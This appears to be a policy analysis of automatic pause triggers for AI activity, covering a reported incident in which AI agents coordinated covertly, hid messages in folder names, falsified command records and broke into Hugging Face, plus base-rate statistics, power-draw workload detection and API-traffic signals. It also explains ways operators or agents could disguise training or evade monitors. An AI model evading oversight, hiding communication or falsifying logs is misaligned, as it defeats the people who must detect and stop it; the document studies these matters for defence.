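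A rule that triggered a pause only when attack activity neared its peak would have acted too late to prevent the intrusion. Most of the recovered actions fell on a single day, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, and METR found that messages on the agents' board peaked on 11 July, the day the intrusion began. Investigators also reconstructed the record of actions afterwards, so no one could have used it to trigger a pause at the time.

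A count of entries in the package store would have been available earlier. The store held about 20 million files and folders when OpenAI copied the records on 20 July. Only about 1.2 million belonged to messages, but METR's initial inspection suggested that less than 5 per cent of the rest came from ordinary use. A limit on new entries might therefore have tripped without anyone reading or understanding the messages. We can't work out when it would have tripped without daily totals and a baseline from normal weeks.

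OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of chains of thought, the written reasoning a model produces as it works. After its own replay, it says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That alert would have come much later than the port-sweep alert, but a record of agents planning to get around a restriction would be harder to dismiss. OpenAI made this assessment itself, already knowing what to look for, and it gives no false-alarm rate.

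Agents could also interfere with some of the evidence. METR found falsified records of commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied, all of which appeared to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless the monitors used a separate record. The agents made little effort to disguise their written reasoning, so for now that reasoning may be the more reliable signal.

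### A pause unless someone objects

OpenAI has adopted a rule close to an automatic trigger. It expects its safety, security and research teams to pause the activity if they receive an alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody responds to an alert.

The rule accompanies the new chain-of-thought monitoring. If it had also covered the security tool, the alert of 19 July should have led to a pause by about 12:33, two hours before agents reached the internal store of secrets. The responders had confirmed on 27 June that the activity was real, so they could not have called the alert false. They might still have called it harmless, and the rule would need to address that possibility.

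This kind of default is most useful when few people are at work. The alerts of 27 June, 5 July and 19 July all came on weekends, and the intrusion also began on a weekend.

Whether an automatic pause on 27 June would have prevented the break-in is much less certain. Two weeks is a long time to respond, and the agents had held administrator rights for only a day. But the July pause fixed one flaw and the agents escaped through another, so a short pause in June could easily have ended the same way. A stock market can reopen after 15 minutes because traders use the time to reconsider. Here, a restart should have depended on showing that the agents could no longer communicate or reach the internet. This is close to Gruetzemacher's condition that a stop should last until someone has verified that the threat is gone.

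### The missing count of harmless alerts

Judging the port-sweep rule requires knowing how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. OpenAI's report does not give that number, and METR could not supply it because its investigation did not cover the company's response. Pausing a test after each alert would cause little disruption if the tool reported one port sweep a month, but staff would soon switch the rule off if it reported several an hour.

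We know about this case because it ended badly. Other groups of agents may have left notes in a shared service, set off an alert and then finished their work without harming anyone, and no company would publish a long report about them. METR has asked AI companies to log incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically, according to The Decoder. Such a log would help, but testing a trigger would also require records of the alerts that staff investigated and dismissed, with the reason for each dismissal.

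## How often would a trigger fire by mistake?

A trigger that looks accurate can still be wrong nearly every time it fires if it checks often and real emergencies are rare. Even a small chance of error per check adds up to many false alarms over thousands of checks.

Suppose a trigger checks a signal every hour, or 8,760 times a year. When nothing is wrong, each check has a 0.1 per cent chance of tripping it. Real emergencies occur once in ten years, and the trigger catches 90 per cent of them. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the true ones for AI.

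The trigger would produce about 8.8 false trips a year (8,760 × 0.001) and 0.09 true ones (0.1 × 0.9), so only about 1 per cent of all trips would be true (0.09 ÷ 8.85). Operators would see a false trip roughly every six weeks and a true one roughly every 11 years.

Catching every emergency would raise precision only to 1.1 per cent. Reducing the false-trip chance helps far more, but that chance has to fall to about 1 in 100,000 per check before half of all trips are real. The table shows how precision changes with the false-trip chance and the base rate.

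| False-trip chance per check | False trips a year | Precision, one emergency in ten years | Precision, one emergency a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.8 | 1% | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.88 | 9% | 51% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09 | 51% | 91% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 91% | 99% |

The chance of a false trip on each check means little unless we know how often the trigger checks. With the same 0.1 per cent chance, a trigger that checked every minute would produce about 526 false trips a year. Many of these would come in clusters, because one unusually busy evening affects many checks in a row.

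It would also be hard to show that a trigger met the 1-in-100,000 standard. To be 95 per cent confident that it did, an operator would need about 300,000 checks without a false trip. Hourly checks at one site would take 34 years to reach that number, and AI companies replace their systems every few months. A hundred similar sites could provide the same evidence in about four months, but only if their errors were independent. A single software update could make them all trip together.

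### The same problem in computer security

An intrusion detection system scans records of computer activity and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small network that generates a million records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. Even a system that flagged every affected record would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2 per cent would be real.

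Intrusions are much more frequent in his network than AI emergencies are in the example above, but the network also has many more records to check. The share of checks that coincide with something real is therefore similar, at 2 in 100,000 in his network and about 1 in 100,000 in the example. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) finds that the problem persists and that the field still has no clear idea how low a false-alarm rate needs to be.

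In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed four years of network alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois and found that about 0.01 per cent related to successful attacks. The centre's monitoring tool raised 115.6 million alerts in that time, or between 24,000 and 134,000 a day. The percentage counts alerts rather than attacks, and one break-in in November 2021 set off more than 1,000 alerts. The tool could still not detect 4 of the 11 successful attacks in the period. The centre's network is unusually open, so the percentage may differ at other organisations.

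About half of the alerts were "benign triggers", in which the tool correctly detected its target activity but the activity had a legitimate explanation. The port sweep that OpenAI's staff let pass on 27 June 2026 may have looked like one of these. Whether such an alert counts as false depends on what happens next, so a false-trip rate is difficult to measure even with complete records.

Where people review alerts, they can filter out many of these errors. *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) describes a detector for malicious commands that produced far more false positives than its developers expected, which they traced to the base rate. They still thought this was better than missing attacks, provided analysts were available to sort through the results. With an automatic pause, no analyst checks the alert first, so each false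 positive causes a mistaken pause.

### When a trigger that is usually wrong is worth having

Low precision is acceptable if a false trip does much less harm than a missed emergency. Let *p* be the probability that there is an emergency when the signal crosses its threshold. Let C_false be the harm from pausing when there is no emergency, and C_miss the harm from failing to pause when there is one.

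The expected cost of pausing is (1 − *p*) × C_false, and the expected cost of carrying on is *p* × C_miss. Pausing is cheaper when

(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

which rearranges to

*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss).

If a false trip costs $1 billion and a missed emergency costs $100 billion, a pause breaks even when the probability of a real emergency is 1/101, or just under 1 per cent. The trigger in the example has a precision just over 1 per cent, so it barely clears that threshold. In an average year, its false trips would cost about $8.8 billion and its true trips would avert about $9 billion of harm.

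A trigger's precision is an average over strong and weak signals, so the trigger can pass this test overall even if the pauses set off by its weakest signals fail it. The operator should raise the threshold until pausing on a signal that only just reaches it would, on average, do as much good as harm.

The result also depends heavily on the cost of a missed emergency, which is the figure people are least likely to agree on. At $10 trillion, the break-even probability falls to 0.01 per cent. Above about $88 trillion, it falls below the chance of an emergency starting in any given hour, and by the formula, pausing every hour is then worthwhile even without a signal. Someone who believes the cost is that high has an argument for stopping the activity altogether, and a trigger would add little.

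The break-even probability is also lower when a mistaken pause does little harm. Since 2020 the supercomputing centre that Yang and colleagues studied has used a router that automatically blocks internet addresses linked to some alerts. A mistaken block affects little beyond the address concerned, so the router can reasonably act on weak evidence. Halting a whole AI service would need much stronger evidence.

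The derivation assumes that a pause prevents all of the harm. If it prevents only half, the break-even probability rises to about 2 per cent, and if it prevents a tenth, to about 9 per cent. The example trigger would fail in both cases. The assumption is a serious weakness because a pause can stop activity without removing its cause, as OpenAI's two-day pause in July 2026 did.

### What people do after repeated false trips

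The calculation also assumes that the trigger is still on when an emergency arrives. In the example, there are about 97 false trips for every true one. If managers switched the trigger off after the fifth false trip, it would stay on for about seven months on average and have roughly a 5 per cent chance of catching an emergency in that time.

After their trigger fired by mistake in 1997, stock exchanges made it less sensitive, and it then failed to fire during the flash crash of 2010.

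Security staff often make a similar compromise by adding an exclusion, a condition under which a rule no longer raises an alarm. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) examined nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a shared collection of rules for detecting attacks. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and removed them 304 times. An estimated 86.7 per cent of exclusions were still in force three years later. When a rule was the collection's only one for an attack technique, its exclusions lasted about as long as those on other rules, which suggests that nobody was reviewing the most important exclusions first.

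Each exclusion can be sensible by itself. An engineer who kept getting port-sweep alerts from hacking tests might exclude those tests, but that would have silenced the 27 June alert.

Better rules can avoid some of this pressure. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025), a study of network detection rules, found that rules that relied on indirect signs of an attack, or did not separate successful attacks from failed ones, caused much more work for analysts. Applying the study's design principles at a security centre reduced the workload while maintaining coverage. An AI trigger could similarly fire only when an agent reaches the internet without permission, rather than whenever it tries, though the warning would then come later.

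Frequent false alarms may also change how individuals respond, an effect known as alarm fatigue. In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on this in intrusion detection. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reports a later one at the University of North Carolina Wilmington. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers, mostly from computing courses and mailing lists, to two groups and analysed data from 51 of them. Each person judged 50 simulated alarms about logins from distant cities. Half of the alarms were false in one group, and 86 per cent in the other.

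The group with more false alarms took about 40 per cent longer. When its members escalated an alarm as real, they were right 33 per cent of the time at the median, compared with 80 per cent in the other group. Most of that difference is probably due to the smaller share of real alarms they saw rather than to worse judgement. If they had made errors at the same rates as the other group, they would still have been right only about 40 per cent of the time, because they saw only seven real alarms. Both groups caught about 85 per cent of real alarms at the median, with no significant difference. A session of under an hour may also be too short to produce fatigue.

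Hospitals have longer experience with frequent alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) covers every monitor alarm in five intensive care units over 31 days. Monitors for 461 patients generated 2,558,760 alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Trained nurses checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms and judged 88.8 per cent false. Drew and colleagues warn that staff sometimes silence alarms without checking the patient, or disable them permanently. The paper cites a patient who died after repeated low-heart-rate alarms that nobody on the unit remembered hearing.

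In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours and measured how quickly the nurses responded to alarms. For each alarm, the researchers counted how many of the same patient's alarms in the previous two hours had needed no action. The table gives the response times from their statistical model.

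| Alarms needing no action in previous two hours | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Nurses responded more slowly after more unnecessary alarms, which is consistent with alarm fatigue but does not prove it. A patient who sets off many alarms may also keep a nurse busy, and the sample was too small to adjust for workload. On the general ward, the median observed response time was lowest in the group with the most alarms, at 8.3 minutes, so the slower modelled time there came from a minority of very late responses.

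These findings apply only indirectly to an automatic pause, which starts whether or not anyone is paying attention. An operator would also see a trip every few weeks rather than hundreds of alarms a day. The greater danger may come at the restart, when staff who have handled eight false trips in a year assume the ninth is false too.

### Waiting for more evidence

A trigger can avoid many false trips by firing only if a signal persists. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports that 87 per cent of 565,413 monitor alarms in a Kenyan neonatal unit lasted 30 seconds or less. Delaying each alarm by just over 30 seconds would have removed most of them, but would also have delayed every alarm about a baby who needed help.

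A method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, makes better use of the waiting time by adding up evidence from successive readings. It works as follows:

1. Measure how far the latest reading is above the baseline, in standard deviations (a measure of the signal's normal variation).
2. Subtract a fixed allowance. The statistical software JMP uses half the size of the rise the operator wants to detect, unless the operator chooses another value.
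3. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
4. Trip when the total reaches a threshold.

The next table uses invented hourly readings and a threshold of 4. The operator wants to detect a rise of one standard deviation, so the allowance is 0.5.

| Hour | Reading | Reading minus 0.5 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 |
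| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 1.8 | 1.3 | 4.2 (trip) |

A simpler rule that tripped on any single reading above 3 would have missed this rise. A CUSUM threshold of 2.5 would have tripped an hour earlier, but chance variation would also trip it more often.

*Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the trade-off between quick detection and false alarms with a simulated signal that rises by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 readings. The rise is too small to see by eye. On the paper's scale, a threshold of 2 detected it 60 readings after it happened, while a threshold of 1 caused a false alarm at reading 112.

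They also show that when false alarms are very rare, the average delay is approximately |ln α| / D checks, where α is the false-trip chance per check and D measures how much the readings change in an emergency. For normally distributed readings that rise by δ standard deviations, D is δ²/2. No other method can achieve a much shorter average delay under the same conditions.

Because the delay depends on the logarithm of α, a large cut in false trips can add little time. Lowering α from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 adds about 4.6/D checks. With hourly checks, that is about one extra hour for a rise of three standard deviations, nine hours for a rise of one, and more than a month for a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation.

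The formula assumes that readings are independent and that the baseline is known and stable, but both assumptions may be false for AI activity. The acceptable delay also depends on the emergency. Nine more hours would have mattered little in May 2026, when OpenAI's agents were starting to use their message board. In July, a nine-hour delay would have lasted through most of the agents' advance from their first commands at Hugging Face to administrator-level access.

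## Can unusual computing use serve as a trigger?

Computing use is the easiest candidate signal to quantify, but it is a poor indicator of danger. AI computing grows so quickly that a few months of normal growth can look like a surge, and an AI system can do serious damage using only the computing its operator assigned to it.

### Where the sensors sit

Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). Counters inside each GPU record its utilisation (the share of time it spends working), memory use, temperature and power draw. Software can read these counters about once a second, but a dishonest operator could make that software report false values. An outsider can measure power independently by clamping a probe around a chip's power cable or putting a meter where electricity enters the building.

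Network taps, which copy the data passing along a cable, could record traffic between chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the design of suitable taps among the unsolved engineering problems. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a tap at the edge of a data centre, which would cover every link to the outside world but not traffic between the chips inside.

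A cloud provider's account records also show how many chips each customer is renting, but a customer can keep each account's total low by splitting one job among several accounts or providers.

| Quantity | Where the sensor sits | How soon a reading arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Chip utilisation | Inside each chip | About a second |
| Power draw | Chip's power cable or building's supply | Seconds at the chip; about five minutes to identify training at the building |
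| Traffic between chips | Taps on network cables | Almost at once, if engineers can build suitable taps |
| Cloud account activity | Provider's own records | As soon as the provider assigns the chips |
| Undeclared clusters | Satellites, permits and electricity records | Often during construction, which can take years |

Large undeclared clusters are hard to hide and slow to build. The research group Epoch AI tracks data centres through satellite images, permits and company statements, and its *AI Data Centers* covered 75 sites in August 2026. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that cooling equipment makes large sites identifiable, and that the sites it follows take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt. Sites below 100 megawatts are easier to miss, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, and outsiders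 often cannot tell which company is using a site they have found.

Smaller sites blend in with other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares their electricity use to that of large hospitals, hotels and cold stores, and notes that monitoring it requires the power company's cooperation. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, would cover much smaller clusters, banning any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s outside monitored sites. At the 700 watts per chip given in the agreement's full text, 16 H100s draw about 11 kilowatts before cooling. Satellites will not find a cluster that small, so inspectors would have to rely on chip purchase records.

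### Telling training from inference

A provider can often tell what kind of work a chip is doing without reading the customer's data, because training and inference load the hardware differently. In both, the model processes data and produces an output. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each internal number should change, and updates the numbers. This backward step takes about twice as much computation as producing the output, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

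When many chips train a model together, their power use also rises and falls about once a second, because they draw more power while computing than while exchanging results. Inference has no such regular cycle, because customers' requests start and finish at different times.

Three experiments from 2026 tested how well measurements reveal these differences. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, ran 162 workloads, including scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, on nine GPU models and read nine of the chips' built-in counters once a second. They trained a classifier to label each stretch of readings as training or something else. Five-second stretches worked almost as well as 30-second ones. The counters contain no prompts, training data or model weights.

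Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cable of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded ten million readings a second. Their classifier had to separate training, inference and non-AI work. The test conditions were favourable because each workload ran continuously and every training recording contained at least one complete update of the model, whereas a five-second sample of a real job might not.

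A regulator is more likely to have a meter for a whole building. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, designed a detector for that case and tested it on simulated data. It works as follows:

1. Divide five minutes of power readings into overlapping 16-second frames.
2. Measure how strongly the power rises and falls at each frequency in each frame.
3. Find the strongest frequency path that changes only slowly from frame to frame, since heat and slow chips make the rhythm of a real job drift.
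4. Report training if the average strength along that path exceeds a threshold.

The meter must take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, the detector found only about a third of training windows because the averaging smoothed out the rhythm.

| Experiment | Sensor and data | Undisguised work | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
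| Rahman and Tajdari | Chip counters, 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% accuracy, with 3.06% of other work labelled as training | 43–87% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Cable probe, 930 recordings from one GPU | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Building meter, simulated | At least 96% of training windows detected, with 1% false alarms | 27% of five-minute windows detected; 87% of runs within a day |

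The percentages are not directly comparable, because the tasks and disguises differed. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiment, detection rates were lowest when the evaders had studied the previous classifier's inner workings and the new one had not been trained on that type of disguise. The classifier still detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised jobs that ran on several GPUs, and large training runs always use many GPUs.

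Gargiulo and Kulp's four methods of disguise also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. The method that worked best against the building meter varied the amount of work in each cycle. In a test with a very small language model, it required 93 per cent more computing to reach the same result. It is unknown whether the increase would be as large for a leading model.

A more direct test would check whether a model's weights are changing in memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates this as moderately feasible and less than three years away.

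### Three events a trigger could look for

An unauthorised job is the simplest event to define, because there should be none. An operator can compare the jobs on its chips with a list of approved ones and automatically pause any that do not match. This works only if the list is accurate and an intruder cannot add to it. An outside inspector who distrusts the list can use a classifier to look for training at a site that has declared only inference. The inspector would not notice unauthorised inference there.

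Detecting when an authorised job exceeds its declared size requires a running total of the operations it performs. Regulators usually count floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of computing. Scher and colleagues would require approval for training runs above 10²² FLOP and ban those above 10²⁴. A job running on 1,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second (about 40 per cent of the chip's rated speed), would pass the first limit in about seven hours and the second after 29 days. The operator could set the job to stop at its declared total, and everyone involved would know weeks ahead when it would reach that total.

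An outside inspector with only a power meter has a much harder task, as Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, show. The energy needed for one operation depends on the data, the number format and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. Leaving aside energy for cooling and idle equipment, the most it can hide, as a share of the machine's capacity, is

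*h* × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden

where *h* is the share of capacity that the declared work uses, r_high and r_low are the most and least energy that one declared operation could plausibly take, and r_hidden is the least energy that a hidden operation could take. If the declared work fills half the machine and takes between 1 and 1.5 units of energy per operation, and hidden operations take 1 unit, the operator can hide work equal to a quarter of capacity (0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1). The hidden work must also fit into the machine's spare time.

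In calculations for Nvidia's A100 chips, a power meter could in the worst case fail to rule out hidden work equal to 116 per cent of declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100 because hidden work may use a simpler number format that runs faster. A schedule designed to match the expected energy use hid at least 41 per cent. The upper bound on hidden work fell to 5.9 per cent under the strictest conditions considered, which included letting the inspector rerun the declared work. Power readings alone are therefore too imprecise to enforce a size limit on an operator who is trying to cheat.

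To detect a surge across many sites, someone would have to collect every operator's figures in the same units and at the same time, then add them up. The total would also be ambiguous, because a popular new product can raise computing use at many sites in one afternoon, and so could an AI system spreading to rented chips.

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready various controls are. High means no technological hurdles remain, Medium means real-world use needs significant effort, and Low means no working prototype exists. The paper does not rate the three events themselves, so the table uses its ratings for the closest controls.

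| Event | Readiness of the nearest controls | Measurable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised job | Monitoring at data-centre level: High. Through chip hardware: Low. Through software: Low | Yes, by an operator with a reliable job list; outsiders have only experimental methods |
| Job beyond its declared size | Defining computing thresholds: High. Monitoring through chip hardware: Low | Yes, by the operator; only loosely from outside |
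| Surge across many sites | Deciding which data centres need monitoring: Medium. Monitoring consumer chips: Low | At each site, but without a combined total |

The High rating for data-centre monitoring seems too high for workload classification. Barnett and colleagues group it with simpler measures such as switches that turn chips off, and the building-meter detector had been tested only on simulated data as of October 2026. The Low rating for software now seems too low if the operator is honest, because Rahman and Tajdari have a working classifier. It remains reasonable if the operator might falsify the readings. Baker and colleagues expect that operators could get around both chip-based and external monitoring until researchers make substantial progress.

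### A baseline that keeps moving

Most surge triggers compare current use with a baseline, and for AI computing the baseline itself grows quickly. Suppose normal use triples in a year and an operator fixes a threshold 30 per cent above today's level. After *t* days, normal use has grown by a factor of 3^(t/365). It reaches the threshold when that factor equals 1.3:

t = 365 × ln(1.3) / ln(3) ≈ 87 days.

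The trigger also becomes more sensitive every day until then, although nobody has changed it.

| Days since the operator set the threshold | Normal use (start = 100) | Extra use needed to trip it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 30% |
| 30 | 109 | 19% |
| 60 | 120 | 9% |
| 87 | 130 | Almost none |

A threshold at double the starting level would last 230 days, but on the first day it would ignore anything short of a doubling.

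The usual remedy is a moving baseline, such as average use over the previous 28 days. If use triples each year, normal use stays about 4 per cent above that average. Ordinary growth would therefore not trip a threshold set 30 per cent above the average, but a sudden jump of about 25 per cent would.

Slow growth can avoid setting off the trigger, however, because each day's increase soon becomes part of the baseline. If use rose by 1.8 per cent every day, it would stay 28 per cent above the 28-day average and never trip the trigger, even though it would double about every 39 days. Even slower growth could hide a large job. If a hidden job started small and expanded so that total use rose by 1 per cent a day, it would take up nearly half of all computing after 90 days, while total use would never have been more than about 15 per cent above the baseline. The stock market rule has the same weakness.

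An operator can reduce this problem by raising the baseline only when it installs more chips or approves a new job. Unexplained growth would then add up until it tripped the trigger. CUSUM, the running-total method described earlier, would also work better with this baseline than with one that rises with every increase in use. However, this approach adds paperwork, and staff who approve increases every week may stop checking them closely.

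A percentage threshold can also be impossible to reach. *Unlocking AI Data Center Interconnection Capacity* (2026) models an inference site whose average load is 92 per cent of its peak. If that peak is the most the site can draw, its load can never reach a threshold set 30 per cent above average. At a nearly full site, an unauthorised job would instead displace other work, so the operator should track how much each job uses as well as the total.

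Regulators might need to lower their limits on the size of training runs at the same time as operators raise their surge thresholds. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) favour limits on training runs as the main trigger for a pause because computing is easy to count. They acknowledge that better training methods reduce the computing needed for a given ability, so a fixed limit gradually lets through more capable models. They suggest that experts revise the limit regularly and lower it when a model matches earlier performance with less computing.

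### False alarms, fakes and delays

Computing use does well on measurability, the first of the four tests, at least inside a company that can trust its own records. Its false-alarm rate depends heavily on how the trigger uses the readings. A detector with a 1 per cent chance of error in each five-minute window would raise about three false alarms a day at a site doing no large training runs (288 × 0.01). If Rahman and Tajdari's 3.06 per cent error rate applied to every 30-second window, a single chip would produce about 88 false alarms a day.

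Combining evidence over a day makes false alarms much rarer. Kimpson and colleagues tested a method that does this for a building meter and recorded three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days, close to their target of one in 1,000. At the target rate, 75 sites that restarted the test each morning would have about 27 false alarms a year between them. That might be tolerable if each false alarm paused one job, but not if it closed a data centre.

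The detector could perform worse at real sites than in the simulation, because other workloads and equipment also produce regular rhythms. Processing a large batch of requests can produce a training-like cycle, and one A100's own power controller produced a pulse within the frequency range that the detector searches. False alarms from such sources would recur whenever the equipment ran. Each site would need a period of known normal operation to set its threshold, plus a list of harmless rhythms, but an operator who saw the list could make its training imitate one of them.

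Faking an emergency looks fairly easy. A vandal could rent chips and imitate training with a simple program that switches between heavy and light work once a second. Kimpson and colleagues don't test such decoys because an operator hiding its training has no reason to use them. However, a competitor might use them to shut the site down.

Hiding the cycles is harder but possible, because a large battery between the chips and the meter could charge and discharge with each cycle so that the meter recorded a flat load. Operators may install such equipment anyway to protect the power grid. An inspector could place a second meter between the battery and the chips, if the operator allowed it.

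Detecting unusual computing use takes minutes to a day. That is fast enough for training runs that last weeks, but may be too slow for a fast attack by AI agents, which might not produce unusual readings.

### Danger without extra computing

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, they were running on chips assigned to inference, so even a perfect workload classifier would have reported the inference that OpenAI expected. The surge on 4 July overloaded the package store, which is a shared storage service, so a trigger that monitored only AI chips would probably have missed it.

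A dangerous system may also need very little hardware. Scher and colleagues would allow 16 H100s outside monitored sites. If each has the common 80 gigabytes of memory, together they have 1,280 gigabytes, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter, with some room left to run it. Barnett and colleagues note that once someone has trained a dangerous system, controls on training matter less and authorities would need to focus on inference.

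*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation as models gain more ability from extra computing during inference. Agents that carry out AI research, for example, do much of their work through inference, and their power use can resemble that of a customer service workload. California's proposed cap on automated AI research would therefore depend on companies labelling their own jobs correctly.

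## Can surges in API traffic or agent activity serve as a trigger?

Counts of requests, accounts and agent actions reveal more about what people and agents do with AI models than power or chip readings. A provider can use them to stop a single runaway account within seconds. They are much weaker triggers for a broader pause, because ordinary usage grows very fast and one person with a short program can add a million "agents" to the total.

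### What a provider can count

| Count | What a rise may reveal | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests sent through an API | More demand for the model | How much work each request involves |
| Tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes | More work per request, such as long coding tasks | Whether the work affects anything outside the model |
| Simultaneous sessions | More agents running side by side | What the agents are doing |
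| Tool calls | More actions on files, websites and other systems | Which actions are harmful |
| Messages between agents | Agents starting to coordinate | Messages on channels that nobody monitors |
| New accounts | New customers, or one customer multiplying | Whether anyone uses the accounts |

Tool calls are probably the most useful of these signals, since an agent usually needs a tool to affect anything outside its own conversation. Messages between agents would be a more direct sign of coordination, but someone has to know where to find them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents wrote their messages into folder names.

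Total API traffic can stay flat while the mix of requests changes. Suppose a provider handles a million requests an hour, 100,000 from agents using tools and the rest from people chatting. Agent requests could quadruple to 400,000 without changing the total if chat requests fell to 600,000 as people logged off for the night.

Token counts can also jump while the number of requests stays level. OpenRouter is a service that passes developers' requests on to many companies' models. Programming prompts there average more than 20,000 tokens, according to a summary of an OpenRouter study by Empirical Economics of AI. If prompts of that size replaced one in ten 500-token chat messages, the models would receive about five times as many tokens.

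A dangerous group of agents may be too small to stand out in total traffic or agent counts. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. The July break-in at Hugging Face involved about 1,200 agents on the main message board. That many agents would have added only 4 per cent to the number on a platform of that size.

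### Growth of 80 times a year

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company's revenue and usage grew 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter of 2026 (Fortune, 2026), which works out to usage roughly tripling in three months. According to VentureBeat, he said the company had struggled to find enough computing because it had planned for tenfold growth a year.

Normal growth at that pace would soon reach a fixed threshold. When use triples in a year, it reaches a threshold 30 per cent above the starting level in 87 days, as the computing example showed, and faster growth reaches it sooner.

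| Growth in a year | Days to reach a threshold 30% above the start | Days to reach double the start |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold, as Anthropic planned | 42 | 110 |
| 80-fold, the pace of early 2026 | 22 | 58 |

A moving baseline works better but leaves little room for ordinary variation. At 80-fold growth, use on a normal day is about 18 per cent above the average of the previous 28 days. A further rise of about 10 per cent would therefore trip a threshold set 30 per cent above that average.

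Many harmless events could cause a rise of that size. Paid subscriptions to Anthropic's Claude more than doubled in early 2026, partly because of a Super Bowl advertising campaign, according to Claw Times. Outages can also raise the count, because software often resends failed requests. If every program retries three times before giving up, requests quadruple even though demand is the same. A trigger that then paused the service would prolong the outage.

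A limit on how many agents one user can run has a similar problem. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent, says he sometimes runs tens of thousands of agents at once, according to Particle.news' *Anthropic’s Claude Code Orchestrates Thousands of AI Agents and Widens Engineering Output*. A limit low enough to catch the 1,200 agents of July would also stop him.

A ratio avoids some of these difficulties because its two parts grow together. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that an automatic monitor on Anthropic's internal platform checks every agent action before it takes effect. In August, the monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that is at least 21,000 blocked actions, or about 29 an hour.

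The block rate is a more promising signal than the volume of activity, because a jump from one in 47,000 to one in 10,000 would stand out however many agents were running. A single blocked action would be too sensitive a trigger, since the company would never get any work done if it paused the platform each time. The block rate would still need a new baseline whenever the company changed the model or the monitor. An agent could also lower the rate by carrying out thousands of harmless actions, and the published figures do not show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

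### The million agents of Moltbook

The best-documented surge in agent accounts began in late January 2026 on Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents modelled on Reddit. Many of the agents ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people give an AI model tools and leave it running as a personal assistant. *Humans are infiltrating the social network for AI bots* reported that more than 30,000 agents were using the site on Friday 30 January. By Sunday the site reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, according to eWeek's *Inside Moltbook*. Almost any trigger based on new agent accounts would have been set off that weekend.

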